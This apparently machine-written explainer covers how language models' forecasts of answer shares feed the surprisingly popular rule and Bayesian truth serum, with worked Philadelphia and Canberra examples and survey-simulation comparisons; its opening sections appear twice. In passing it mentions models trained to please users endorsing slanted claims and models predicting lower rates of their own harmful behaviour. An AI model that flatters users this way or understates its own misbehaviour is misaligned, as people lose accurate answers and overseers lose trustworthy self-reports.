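# Calibration of language models' forecasts of how others will answer

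## Answers, forecasts and two rules that compare them

A share forecast is a prediction of how a group will split over a question, such as "70% of them will say yes." Researchers have long collected such forecasts from people, and they now also collect them from large language models. Two methods for handling questions without an answer key depend on these forecasts. The surprisingly popular rule (SP) picks an answer by comparing the forecasts with the answers respondents actually give. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) makes much the same comparison to reward respondents for honesty. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's forecasts are good enough for either purpose, and what happens to the result when they aren't.

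A respondent is whoever answers the question, whether a person, a language model, or a single sampled run of a model. The reference population is the set of respondents that a forecast is about. The answer share is the fraction of that population that gives a particular answer.

### When the majority is wrong

Without an answer key, the obvious method is to ask many respondents and take the most common answer. The classic defence of this majority vote is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers and each voter independently picks the right one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the crowd grows. With *p* = 0.6, the majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) point out in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* that if *p* is below one half, the chance of a correct majority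 falls to zero as the crowd grows. With *p* = 0.4, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

Such questions are easy to find. The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It comes from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), the paper that introduced SP. Most people who get this wrong recall only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state, and conclude that it must be the capital. A minority also knows that the capital is Harrisburg. The crowd therefore has the information it needs, but a vote gives the better-informed answers no extra weight.

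The same paper has a less familiar example that I find more telling about what voting does to shared knowledge.

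## Answers, forecasts and two rules that compare them

A share forecast is a prediction of how a group will split over a question, such as "70% of them will say yes." Researchers have long collected such forecasts from people and now also collect them from large language models. Two methods for handling questions without an answer key depend on these forecasts. The surprisingly popular rule (SP) compares the forecasts with respondents' actual answers and uses the comparison to pick an answer. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) makes much the same comparison to pay respondents for honesty. Only testing can show whether a language model's forecasts are good enough for either purpose, and what happens to the result when they aren't.

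A respondent is whoever answers the question, whether a person, a language model, or a single sampled run of a model. The reference population is the set of respondents that a forecast is about. The answer share is the fraction of that population that gives a particular answer.

### When the majority is wrong

Without an answer key, the obvious procedure is to ask many respondents and take the most frequent answer. The classic defence of this majority vote is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers and each voter independently picks the right one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the crowd grows. With *p* = 0.6, the majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) point out in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* that if *p* is below one half, this chance approaches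 zero as the crowd grows. With *p* = 0.4, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

Such questions are easy to find. The standard example, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, comes from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), the paper that introduced SP. Most people who get this wrong probably recall only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state and conclude that it must be the capital. A minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg. The crowd therefore has the information it needs, but a vote gives no extra weight to the people who have it.

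A majority vote can even be less accurate than the average voter. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to guess the market price of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The average professional had about a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 piece above $30,000, while the majority did so only about 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned toward a low price. This is sensible for one person judging an unfamiliar picture, but a vote counts that shared knowledge once per voter.

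Language models have a similar problem because they learn from overlapping text. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) looked at competition mathematics problems that more than one model got wrong. The models gave the same wrong answer on 53% of them, although mathematics problems usually allow many different mistakes.

Weighting each answer by the respondent's confidence doesn't correct the vote on the Philadelphia question, because the two camps are about equally confident. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that the useful quantity would be "how confident they are that they have unique information", which an ordinary confidence rating doesn't measure.

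The 2017 paper makes a sharper argument with two constructed questions, modelled on ideally rational respondents. On both questions, two thirds vote YES with confidence 2/3 and one third vote NO with confidence 5/6. The right answer is NO on the first question and YES on the second, so no procedure that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. However, the respondents' forecasts of each other's votes differ between the questions. On the first, the YES voters forecast that 6/7 of the crowd will say YES and the NO voters forecast 5/7, for an average of about 81%. On the second, the forecasts are 1/2 and 1/4, for an average of about 42%. The actual YES share is 67% both times, which is below the average forecast on the first question and above it on the second.

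### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues used the two-question format in one of their studies of US state capitals. They showed each respondent a statement such as "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" and asked whether it was more likely true or false. They then asked, "What percentage of other people do you think thought (a) was true", where (a) was the first question. The reply to the first question is the respondent's answer, and the reply to the second is the share forecast.

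For a question with two options, SP works as follows:

1. Count the answers to get the observed share of YES.
2. Average the YES forecasts of all respondents, whichever way they answered.
3. Subtract the average forecast from the observed share. The result is the surprise gap for YES.
4. If the gap is positive, select YES. If it is negative, select NO.

The two shares add up to 100%, and so do the two forecasts, so the surprise gap for NO is the gap for YES with the opposite sign. Exactly one answer is therefore surprisingly popular unless the gap is zero. SP works like a majority vote, except that the share answering YES must exceed the respondents' average forecast of that share instead of 50%.

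Take some made-up but convenient numbers for Philadelphia. Suppose that 80% of respondents answer YES, and that these respondents forecast a YES share of 95%. The other 20% answer NO. They know that theirs is the less familiar fact, so they forecast a YES share of 80%. The average forecast is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 76% + 16% = 92%.

The observed share of YES is 80% and its average forecast is 92%, so its surprise gap is 80 − 92 = −12 percentage points. NO has an observed share of 20% and an average forecast of 8%, so its gap is +12 points. SP selects NO, which is correct, even though the majority answered YES.

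In this example, the NO camp's forecast is exactly right, so the whole 12-point gap comes from the YES camp, which makes up 80% of the crowd and overshoots by 15 points (0.80 × 15 = 12).

Real respondents produced a similar pattern with less extreme numbers. *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019), a blog post quoting McCoy, reports that 33% of a group of MIT students answered NO, against an average forecast of 23%. The majority was wrong by two to one, but the correct answer, NO, was 10 points more common than forecast.

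SP agrees with majority vote when the majority's answer is more popular than respondents predicted. Prelec and colleagues also asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Most respondents said YES, and their share was higher than the average forecast, so SP and majority vote both chose YES. Across 490 items in their studies, which covered state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, SP made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the state capitals alone, it made 48% fewer.

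A wrong answer should tend to be chosen less often than forecast because of how rational respondents reason from their own evidence to other people's. Prelec and colleagues prove that SP finds the best answer given the respondents' evidence, but that answer can still be false if the evidence is misleading.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) in 2004, thirteen years before SP, and for a different purpose. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) explains that SP takes the reports as given and selects an answer from them, while BTS sets each participant's payment so that honest reporting is worthwhile. BTS also suits questions whose answers only the respondent could ever check. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a drug trial in which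 participants must report whether they drank alcohol.

The respondent again gives an answer and a share forecast, and is paid for each. The payment for the answer is based on the logarithm of the ratio between its observed share and the share the respondents collectively forecast, so it is positive when the answer is more common than forecast and negative when it is less common. The payment for the forecast is higher the closer the forecast is to the observed shares. In the Philadelphia example, the NO respondents do well on both parts because their answer is more common than forecast and their forecast of 80% is exact, while the YES respondents do badly on both.

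Rewarding an answer for being surprisingly common is meant to encourage honesty. Holding an opinion is some evidence that others hold it, so respondents should expect their own opinion to be more common than the rest of the crowd forecasts. They should therefore expect the highest reward from reporting what they believe.

That reasoning assumes that everyone else is honest and that respondents start from the same background beliefs. Lehmann notes that respondents can collude on dishonest reports that earn them at least as much. He also finds that most experiments on BTS told participants that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining the scoring, so the results mainly reflect the effect of that announcement. For a language model, the payment is just a score, which an operator might use to rank or train models.

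### People, other models, and runs of the same model

The question "What percentage of others will say YES?" needs to specify who the others are. Prelec and colleagues had two groups of respondents in their art study, gallery professionals and MIT students without art training, so they asked each respondent for two forecasts per artwork, one about each group.

A language model may forecast the answers of three quite different reference populations. These are people (such as the adults of a country or the participants in a survey), other models, and the same model when asked the same question repeatedly. Repeated runs can disagree because a model normally samples its words at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the output varies.

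Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used both machine populations. For one, they drew 25 answers per question from a single model at each of two temperatures. For the other, they pooled 25 answers from each of five models, for 125 votes per question. They requested the share forecasts in separate samples, so no forecast was paired with a particular run's vote. The two-option SP rule still works without this pairing, because it needs only the average forecast. BTS requires the pairing because it scores each respondent on an answer and a forecast together.

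A forecast can be accurate for one population and inaccurate for another. For example, a model might answer YES to a question in 24 of 25 runs (96%), while a panel of five models answers YES in 80 of 125 runs (64%) and 45% of surveyed people answer YES. A forecast of 95% would be one point too low for the model's own runs, 31 points too high for the panel and 50 points too high for the people.

The surprise gap makes sense only if the answers and the forecasts concern the same population. Subtracting a forecast about people from the vote share of five models mostly measures how people and models differ.

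### Why the forecast is the weak input

SP takes the difference between the observed share and the average forecast. The observed share is a count of actual answers. It can be noisy. With 25 independent respondents and a true share of 80%, the standard error is 8 percentage points, though more respondents would reduce it. (Some may answer carelessly or dishonestly, which is the problem that BTS addresses.) The average forecast, by contrast, summarizes what respondents claim to expect, and adding respondents does not reduce an error that they share. Twenty-five runs of one model may all err in the same direction.

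In the Philadelphia example, if the YES camp's forecast were 75% instead of 95% and every answer stayed the same, SP would select the wrong answer. The average forecast would fall to 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 80% = 76%, below the observed YES share of 80%.

An operator can't detect bad forecasting by comparing the forecasts with the observed share on a single question, because SP uses that same difference as its signal. A 12-point gap could equally come from a knowledgeable minority or from a crowd that is bad at forecasting.

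People already struggle with the forecasting task. Prelec and colleagues expect that respondents who find it too hard will guess at random or say 50:50, which pulls SP toward majority vote. Something like this may have happened in their trivia study, which recruited online workers. The average forecast lay between 40% and 60% on 81% of the items, compared with 22% in their other studies, even though pilot respondents had split far more unevenly on many of the trivia items. SP cut errors by only 14% in the trivia study.

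A respondent who wants an option to win can also manipulate the result by submitting a dishonestly low forecast for it, which widens its surprise gap. Prelec and colleagues suggest BTS as a remedy because it rewards accurate forecasts. In their computer-based study of state capitals, they used a simpler incentive, a $25 bonus for the 20% of respondents who best predicted the others' beliefs. A language model prompted for a percentage usually has no such stake in its forecast.

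One response is to avoid asking models for forecasts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) instead uses different models' answers to many questions to estimate how those answers are related, without needing the true answers. If we do ask for forecasts, we need many questions to find out how far to trust them. A single miss proves little, but if a model forecasts 90% on each of a hundred questions and the observed shares average 70%, its forecasts are too high. Calibration is the agreement between forecast and observed shares over such a set of questions.

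## What a good forecast is for these rules

Calibration compares forecast and observed shares over many questions. A forecaster who predicted the share exactly every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for SP. To explain why, we first need the argument for why SP works.

### Why the right answer beats its forecast

Prelec and colleagues explain SP with two biased coins, one for the possible world in which Philadelphia is the capital and one for the world in which it isn't. Each respondent's answer is a toss of the actual world's coin. Say the first coin comes up YES 90% of the time and the second 60%. Respondents know both figures but not which coin they are tossing, so they forecast a YES share between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so in a large crowd the actual YES share settles at 60%, which is lower than forecast and makes the NO share higher than forecast.

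The made-up Philadelphia numbers from the previous section fit the same model: 80% answer YES and forecast 95% YES answers, while 20% answer NO and forecast 80%. Suppose that if Harrisburg is the capital, 20% of people have learned this and answer NO, and that if Philadelphia were the capital, everyone would answer YES. Suppose also that Philadelphia's size and history, which everyone knows about, make the odds 12 to 5 that it is the capital.

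- A NO respondent has evidence that exists only if Harrisburg is the capital. They are certain, and forecast 80%.
- A YES respondent would have answered YES for sure in one world and with 80% probability in the other. The odds become 12 × 1 to 5 × 0.8, or 3 to 1, and the forecast is ¾ × 100% + ¼ × 80% = 95%.

The general proof for two options needs two facts. The first is that an answer is more common in the world where it is true. People answer YES when their evidence favours it, so learning that someone answered YES should raise the odds that YES is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by the YES share in the world where YES is true, divided by the YES share in the world where it is false. Here they rise from 12:5 to 3:1, a factor of 1.25, or 100% divided by 80%.

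A rational forecast is also an average of the shares in the two worlds, weighted by how likely the respondent thinks each world is. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) uses the same weighted average for forecasts of a crowd's average belief. The forecast can't exceed the larger of the two shares, and it falls below that share if the respondent has any doubt. Schoenebeck and Tao give a short proof that both camps' forecasts lie strictly between the two shares if both answers occur in both worlds.

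The share of people who give the true answer is the larger of its two possible values, so the average forecast falls below it. This holds even if only a small minority gives the true answer, and also when the majority is right. On the Columbia question, *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) reports that 64% answered YES, while the average forecast was 59%.

### The implied prior

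The respondents in this model know the odds and the possible shares, but the person running the poll knows neither. The pollster can still work out one useful number from the forecasts, the implied prior, which is an answer's expected share before anyone sees evidence on the question.

Write p(A|A) for the average forecast of A's share by those who answer A, and p(A|B) for the average forecast of A's share by those who answer B. Before seeing any evidence, a respondent has probability p(A) of ending up in the A camp and forecasting p(A|A), and otherwise will forecast p(A|B). The average of these possible later forecasts must equal the forecast the respondent would make now:

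p(A) = p(A) × p(A|A) + (1 − p(A)) × p(A|B).

Solving for p(A) gives

p(A) = p(A|B) / (1 − p(A|A) + p(A|B)).

For YES in the Philadelphia example, this is 0.80 / (1 − 0.95 + 0.80) = 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94. Averaging over the two worlds also gives 12/17 × 100% + 5/17 × 80% = 94%.

SP compares the observed share with the average forecast, but this amounts to comparing it with the prior. If *s* is the observed share of A, the average forecast is *s* × p(A|A) + (1 − *s*) × p(A|B). Subtracting this from *s* and rearranging gives

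surprise gap for A = (1 − p(A|A) + p(A|B)) × (*s* − p(A)).

The first factor is positive unless the A camp forecasts 100% and the B camp forecasts 0%. A is therefore surprisingly popular exactly when its observed share exceeds the implied prior. In the example, YES needed more than 94% of the vote to win and got 80%, so the gap is 0.85 × (0.80 − 0.94), or −12 points as before.

*Machine Truth Serum* (2019), which adapts SP to combine the predictions of machine-learning classifiers, uses "prior" for the average forecast (92% in the Philadelphia example) rather than the implied prior (94%). Either figure leads to the same answer when there are two options. But the implied prior depends only on what each camp forecasts, and the average forecast also depends on how many people are in each camp.

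Prelec and colleagues report the average forecasts of each camp in their studies. The last column below applies the formula to those averages to estimate how large a vote each answer needed. The estimates are rough because the prior differs from question to question.

| Study and answer | Forecast by those who gave this answer | Forecast by the others | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, "true" | 73% | 49% | 64% |
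| Trivia, "true" | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Skin lesions, "malignant" | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Art, students, "above $30,000" | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Art, professionals, "above $30,000" | 53% | 14% | 23% |

In the trivia study, the threshold is close to the 50% used in a majority vote. For art, Prelec and colleagues say that SP lowered the threshold for calling a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which agrees well with the last two rows.

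### More than two options

With three or more options, several can be more popular than forecast, so a positive gap no longer identifies a single answer. Prelec and colleagues therefore divide each option's observed share by its implied prior and select the option with the highest ratio. They call this ratio the prediction-normalised vote.

The prior comes from Bayes' rule. Let p(i|k) be the average forecast of option i's share by those who answer k, and imagine drawing two respondents at random before anyone has seen evidence. The chance that the first answers k and the second answers i is p(k) × p(i|k). It is also p(i) × p(k|i), because the order of the two doesn't matter. So

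p(i) = p(k) × p(i|k) / p(k|i).

The priors of all the options add up to 1. Adding both sides over every option i and solving for p(k) gives

p(k) = 1 / [sum over i of p(i|k) / p(k|i)],

which reduces to the earlier formula when there are two options.

A second use of Bayes' rule shows why the highest ratio should belong to the right answer. Call the true answer T. In a large crowd, the observed share of k is the share to be expected when T is true, so

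observed share of k / p(k) = (probability that the k camp gives to T) / (prior probability of T).

The denominator on the right is the same for every k, so the pollster can, without knowing the truth, use the ratios to rank the camps by how much probability they gave to it. In the Philadelphia example, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.059 = 3.4 for NO and 0.80 / 0.94 = 0.85 for YES. The first ratio is four times the second, which matches the probabilities the two camps gave to the truth (100% for NO and 25% for YES).

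In an invented example, the question is which of three cities is the capital of Australia. The background probabilities are 50% for Sydney, 30% for Melbourne and 20% for Canberra. The crowd's answers would split 90/10/0 between Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra if the capital were Sydney, 50/50/0 if it were Melbourne, and 50/40/10 if it were Canberra, the actual capital.

| Answer | Observed share | Average forecast | Surprise gap | Implied prior | Ratio |
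|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 50% | 65.7% | −15.7 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Melbourne | 40% | 31.4% | +8.6 | 28% | 1.43 |
| Canberra | 10% | 2.9% | +7.1 | 2% | 5.00 |

Melbourne has the largest surprise gap, but Canberra has by far the highest ratio. The Sydney camp expects one respondent in 70 to answer Canberra, the Melbourne camp expects one in 35, and the Canberra camp forecasts the true split of 50/40/10. The sum for Canberra's prior is 0.5 × 70 + 0.4 × 35 + 1 = 50, so the prior is 1/50, or 2%.

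The rule works only if people who give the right answer assign it a higher probability than people who give any other answer do. Prelec and colleagues show how this condition can fail. For example, people who answer option 1 might give it a probability of 40%, while people who answer option 2 give 55% to their own answer and 45% to option 1. If option 1 is right, the people who answered option 2 gave it a higher probability than those who chose it, and the rule wrongly selects option 2.

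The rule also has practical difficulties. It needs each camp's forecasts separately, so it can't use forecasts collected apart from the answers. It also divides by forecasts that may be tiny. If the Sydney camp expected one Canberra answer in 140 instead of one in 70, Canberra's ratio would rise from 5 to 8.5. If that camp forecast exactly 0%, as a language model that gives round numbers easily could, Canberra's prior would be zero and Canberra would win if it got any votes.

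Questions with many options also require many respondents. Hosseini and colleagues wanted to recover rankings of four items, which can be ordered in 24 ways, but had only 20 responses per question in each format. They applied the rule to each pair of items rather than to whole rankings.

Prelec and McCoy (2022), in *General identifiability of possible world models for crowd wisdom*, compute the prior as a stationary distribution, which is a set of shares that equals the average of the camps' forecasts when those same shares are the weights. The equation for p(A) above is the two-option case.

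BTS depends on the same prior. Prelec shows that if everyone is honest and the crowd is very large, a respondent's total score is the logarithm of the ratio of their answer's observed share to its prior share, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. In the Philadelphia example, each NO respondent outscores each YES respondent by log 3.4 − log 0.85 = log 4.

### Why exact forecasts don't help

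Suppose every respondent in the Philadelphia example forecast a YES share of exactly 80%. Each forecast would be perfectly accurate, so the average forecast would equal the observed share. The surprise gap would be zero, and SP would have no basis for choosing an answer.

SP requires forecasts that carry information about how people would have answered if the other answer were true. A respondent who is unsure which answer is true takes both possibilities into account when forecasting, but one who has seen the poll's results has no reason to. A language model could be in that position if its training text includes the results or if the operator shows it a tally of earlier answers. Repeated runs of one model would give SP no information if every run could predict exactly how the other runs would split.

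Exact forecasts do less damage when only some of the forecasters make them. In the example, the NO camp is already exact. If half of the YES camp became exact too, the average forecast would fall from 92% to 86% and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 6, but it would still favour NO.

The gap is also zero if all respondents forecast that everyone will agree with them. If 80% answer YES, then 80% forecast a YES share of 100% and 20% forecast 0%, so the average forecast is also 80%.

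What SP needs from forecasts is that they be right on average, given what each respondent knows. Take 17 questions that look just like the Philadelphia one to someone who doesn't know the answer. In 12 of them the big city is the capital and everyone answers YES. In the other 5 it isn't, and 80% answer YES. The YES camp forecasts 95% every time, which is 5 points too low on the 12 questions and 15 points too high on the 5. Counting the size of the YES camp on each question, the errors cancel:

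12 × 1 × (−5) + 5 × 0.8 × 15 = −60 + 60 = 0.

The YES camp's forecasts are wrong on every question, but they are as good as its knowledge allows. The surprise gap for YES is +5 points on each of the 12 questions and −12 points on each of the other 5, so SP selects the right answer on all 17. The gaps also sum to zero over the set.

An operator can use this as a check, because an average surprise gap for YES well above or below zero suggests skewed forecasts. However, the questions must be a fair sample of the kind respondents have in mind, or sensible forecasts can look biased. This could happen with a set like the 80 trivia questions that Prelec and colleagues selected so that the majority in pilot tests was wrong about as often as it was right.

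Forecasts that are right on average should also differ between the YES and NO camps. If they were the same, a respondent's own answer would be no evidence about anyone else's. That happens only if the YES share is the same in both worlds, and then no one could tell the worlds apart by counting the answers.

The two-option rule doesn't need the difference as an input, though. An outsider who knew only the background odds would forecast 94%, and the observed 80% is below that, so the rule still selects NO. So if a language model forecasts in a separate run, without answering the question first, its ideal forecast is the implied prior.

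SP still works when forecasts depart from this ideal in some ways. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) treats a real person's forecast as the rational one plus random noise, and independent noise largely averages out in a big crowd. Prelec and colleagues consider respondents who forecast the split in whichever world they find more likely and ignore the other. People who answer YES would then forecast 100%, and the gap for NO would grow from 12 points to 16.

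### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that respondents share a prior, meaning they agree on the background odds and on how the crowd would split in each possible world, and that this prior is correct. Runs of one model probably share a prior because they come from the same network, but models from different companies may not. A correct prior is harder to get, because a model's training text contains many polls of people but probably little about how a newly assembled panel of models will vote. If the shared prior is wrong, the threshold shifts for every respondent at once.

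Reports must also be honest. Lehmann finds limited and generally weak evidence that truth-telling mechanisms make people more truthful, so a BTS payment doesn't guarantee honesty. Training can also make a language model's stated answer differ from its best guess. For example, a model trained to please users might endorse a claim because the prompt seems slanted towards it.

I think independence is the assumption most likely to fail for language models. It requires that, given the true answer, one respondent's evidence doesn't help predict another's. Models trained on overlapping text can make the same mistake, as they did on the mathematics problems in the previous section. Suppose that a whole panel in the Philadelphia example effectively relies on one toss of the coin. Because Harrisburg is the capital, the toss still has an 80% chance of coming up YES, in which case every member answers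 YES. If they all forecast 95%, as independent respondents should, YES is 5 points more popular than forecast and SP selects it. The panel would be wrong 80% of the time, whatever its size.

The proof also assumes an unlimited crowd. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents and found that SP was almost always right in large samples. But with 30 respondents and 50 questions, its advantage over majority vote was statistically significant in only about 40% of the simulated studies. A small trial can therefore fail to show a benefit even if every other assumption holds.

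Finally, when the majority is wrong, SP relies on an informed group that foresees the majority's error. In the model this follows from rational forecasting, but real respondents may know the answer without realising that others don't. If the NO camp in the Philadelphia example forecast a YES share of 10% instead of 80%, the average forecast would be 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%. The observed 80% would exceed it, so SP would wrongly select YES.

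People's forecasts follow their own beliefs closely. In the skin lesion study, the probability that dermatologists gave to "malignant" had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of colleagues they expected to say so. Some correlation is rational, since one's own evidence is a clue to what others have seen, but Prelec and colleagues warn that respondents may confuse the two quantities. A language model may do the same. When a run has just worked out the right answer, its context contains the correct reasoning but may contain nothing to suggest how others would go wrong.

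## Choosing the population and asking for the forecast

A model can predict other respondents' mistakes only if the prompt specifies who those respondents are. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked, "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" Their two populations were repeated runs of one model and a panel of five open models, and the phrase "language models" describes neither. A model could reasonably take it to mean every model in use, including many stronger than those on the panel.

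### Naming the population

A usable description of the population states who the respondents are, how many answers each one gives and under what conditions. For human respondents, it should include at least a country and a date. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which tests whether models can track changes in public opinion, includes the country, survey year, question and answer options in every prompt.

For models, the conditions include the exact prompt, the temperature and whether the respondent reasons before answering. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of models' knowledge of themselves, specifies the last condition in a prompt. The model reads that it is about to work through an ethical dilemma step by step, but should first forecast the probabilities it will give after reasoning.

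Naming a panel's members helps only if the forecaster has information about them. If a member was released after the forecaster's training cutoff, a description such as "a small open model" will probably help more than the name.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that using "you" to ask a model for a forecast of its own runs biased the forecast without making it more accurate. They measured how often models misbehaved or made mistakes in nine evaluations, for example by abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.24 with their measured rates, compared with 0.28 for their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". On harmful behaviours, the predictions about "you" were 15 percentage points lower than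 those about AI agents in general. This bias may matter less for a question about state capitals, but it could matter when one of the answers is embarrassing.

Earlier research looked more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments and concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but one of those experiments used models specially trained to predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also tried such training, which improved some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour the model was predicting. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a model without such training has special knowledge of its own runs.

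Some models answer so consistently across runs that there is almost no variation to forecast. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly the same likelihood score in all 30 runs on each item. Twenty-five runs of a model like that provide about as much information as one.

### Four output formats

Researchers use four main formats to get answer shares out of a model:

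- Stated percentages: the model writes a number for every option, such as 70% YES and 30% NO.
- Answer-token probabilities: a model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. The operator reads off the probabilities of the option labels and rescales them to total 100%. If "A" has 54%, "B" has 6% and all other tokens share 40%, the result is 90% for A and 10% for B.
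- Counted answers: the operator asks for a single answer many times and counts the replies.
- Simulated persons: each prompt describes a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and asks how that person would answer. The operator counts the replies.

If the population is the forecaster's own runs, only stated percentages give a real forecast. Counting repeated answers measures the observed share a second time, and token probabilities estimate the same share, at least for a model that answers without reasoning first. If either were used as the forecast, SP would depend only on sampling error. With a true share of 80%, the observed shares in two batches of 25 runs would typically differ by about 11 percentage points.

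Any of the four could work for a population of people. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) started with a case where the model didn't have to guess the distribution. They told it how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figures in the prompt. The percentages it stated were much closer, as were the proportions of heads and tails when it wrote out a string of 30 flips.

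The same thing happened with surveys of opinions and book preferences. Meister and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and actual shares. (A forecast of 70/30 when the actual split is 60/40 has an error of 0.10.) GPT-4's average error was 0.23 when it stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote a string of 30 simulated answers and 0.55 when its token probabilities were used as the forecast. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.36, which is lower than the error from token probabilities.

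One reason is that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few options than people's actual answers are, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes. The probabilities can also be incomplete. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), which used the rescaling method above, could obtain only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's models, so any option outside the top five had no recorded probability.

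### The survey response generation study

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Survey Response Generation*, generating 32 million simulated responses with ten open-weight models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three of their four surveys covered vote choice in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections. The fourth had seven questions about social and cultural change in the United States. Each prompt described one real survey participant, and the model predicted that person's answer.

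They tried eight methods. Three used the model's token probabilities. Three forced the model to fill in a fixed format with a single answer, some reasoning followed by a single answer, or a percentage for every option. In the last two, the model wrote freely and then classified its own text, either as one answer or as a set of percentages.

The comparison of answer shares uses predictions averaged within subgroups, such as women or residents of one state. The table shows how the total variation distance changed relative to the most common token method, which uses the probabilities of the reply's first word. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

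| Method | US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities after "My answer is" | +0.049 | −0.120* | −0.202* |
| Single answer, fixed format | +0.045 | −0.165* | −0.287* |
| Reasoning, then single answer | +0.061* | −0.197* | −0.312* |
| Stated percentages | −0.028 | −0.219* | −0.296* |
| Free text, then percentages | +0.038 | −0.216* | −0.319* |

For the 2025 German election, the first-word method had an estimated error of 0.58 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and asking the model to state percentages instead cut that error by about half. Asking for percentages was also the only method in the table that didn't increase the error on the US election, although that difference wasn't significant. On the fourth survey, it reduced the error more than any other method.

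Stated percentages also gave the best calibration for individual people's answers, as opposed to a population's shares, while token probabilities were often poorly calibrated. Ahnert and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast for each option and what the person did (1 for the chosen option, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. If someone chose the second of three options, a forecast of 60/30/10 scores (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.29, and a forecast of 100/0/0 scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. A method that puts nearly all the probability on one option therefore scores badly when it is wrong.

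In all three elections, forcing the model to choose one option worked slightly better than stated percentages for predicting each person's answer. Letting the two Qwen models reason first didn't consistently improve the subgroup shares. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for running questionnaires on language models, also advises against using token probabilities, but it relies partly on this same study.

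Results with other models mostly agree. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared the average of three stated forecasts per question with the shares from five counted answers. On a scale where 100 means identical shares, stated forecasts averaged 80 across five models and counted answers averaged 64. Five answers can only give shares in steps of 20 points, which puts counting at a disadvantage. The smallest of the five models, OLMo-2-7B, did about equally well with both methods.

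In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) simulated US survey participants with two Claude and two Llama models. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical shares and at most 1. The error was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models stated probabilities for each simulated person, and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave one answer per person.

Describing people in more detail doesn't solve the problem with single answers. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, answers from 30 runs, each with a different persona, still varied less than real people's answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found no consistent gain from persona prompts with two small models.

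All these comparisons used people as the reference population. Stated percentages are the sensible default for panels of models too, although this extrapolates from the results on people.

### One prompt or two

An operator could request the answer and the forecast in one prompt. If the answer comes first, the forecast depends on it, as it should, but the model may also adjust the forecast to justify the answer. If the forecast comes first, a model that has just written that 90% will say YES may be more inclined to say YES itself, which would change the observed share that SP is supposed to measure.

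Denisov-Blanch and colleagues avoided this by using separate prompts in separate runs, but this loses the pairing of each answer with a forecast, which BTS and the SP rule for three or more options require.

Using separate prompts also doesn't guarantee that the forecast is free of the model's own answer. A model that reasons will often work out the question before forecasting, and the operator never sees which answer it reached. In the Philadelphia example, a model that hasn't answered the question should forecast 94%. If the model reaches YES in 80% of the forecasting runs and NO in the other 20%, its forecasts will average 92%, the same as with paired forecasts.

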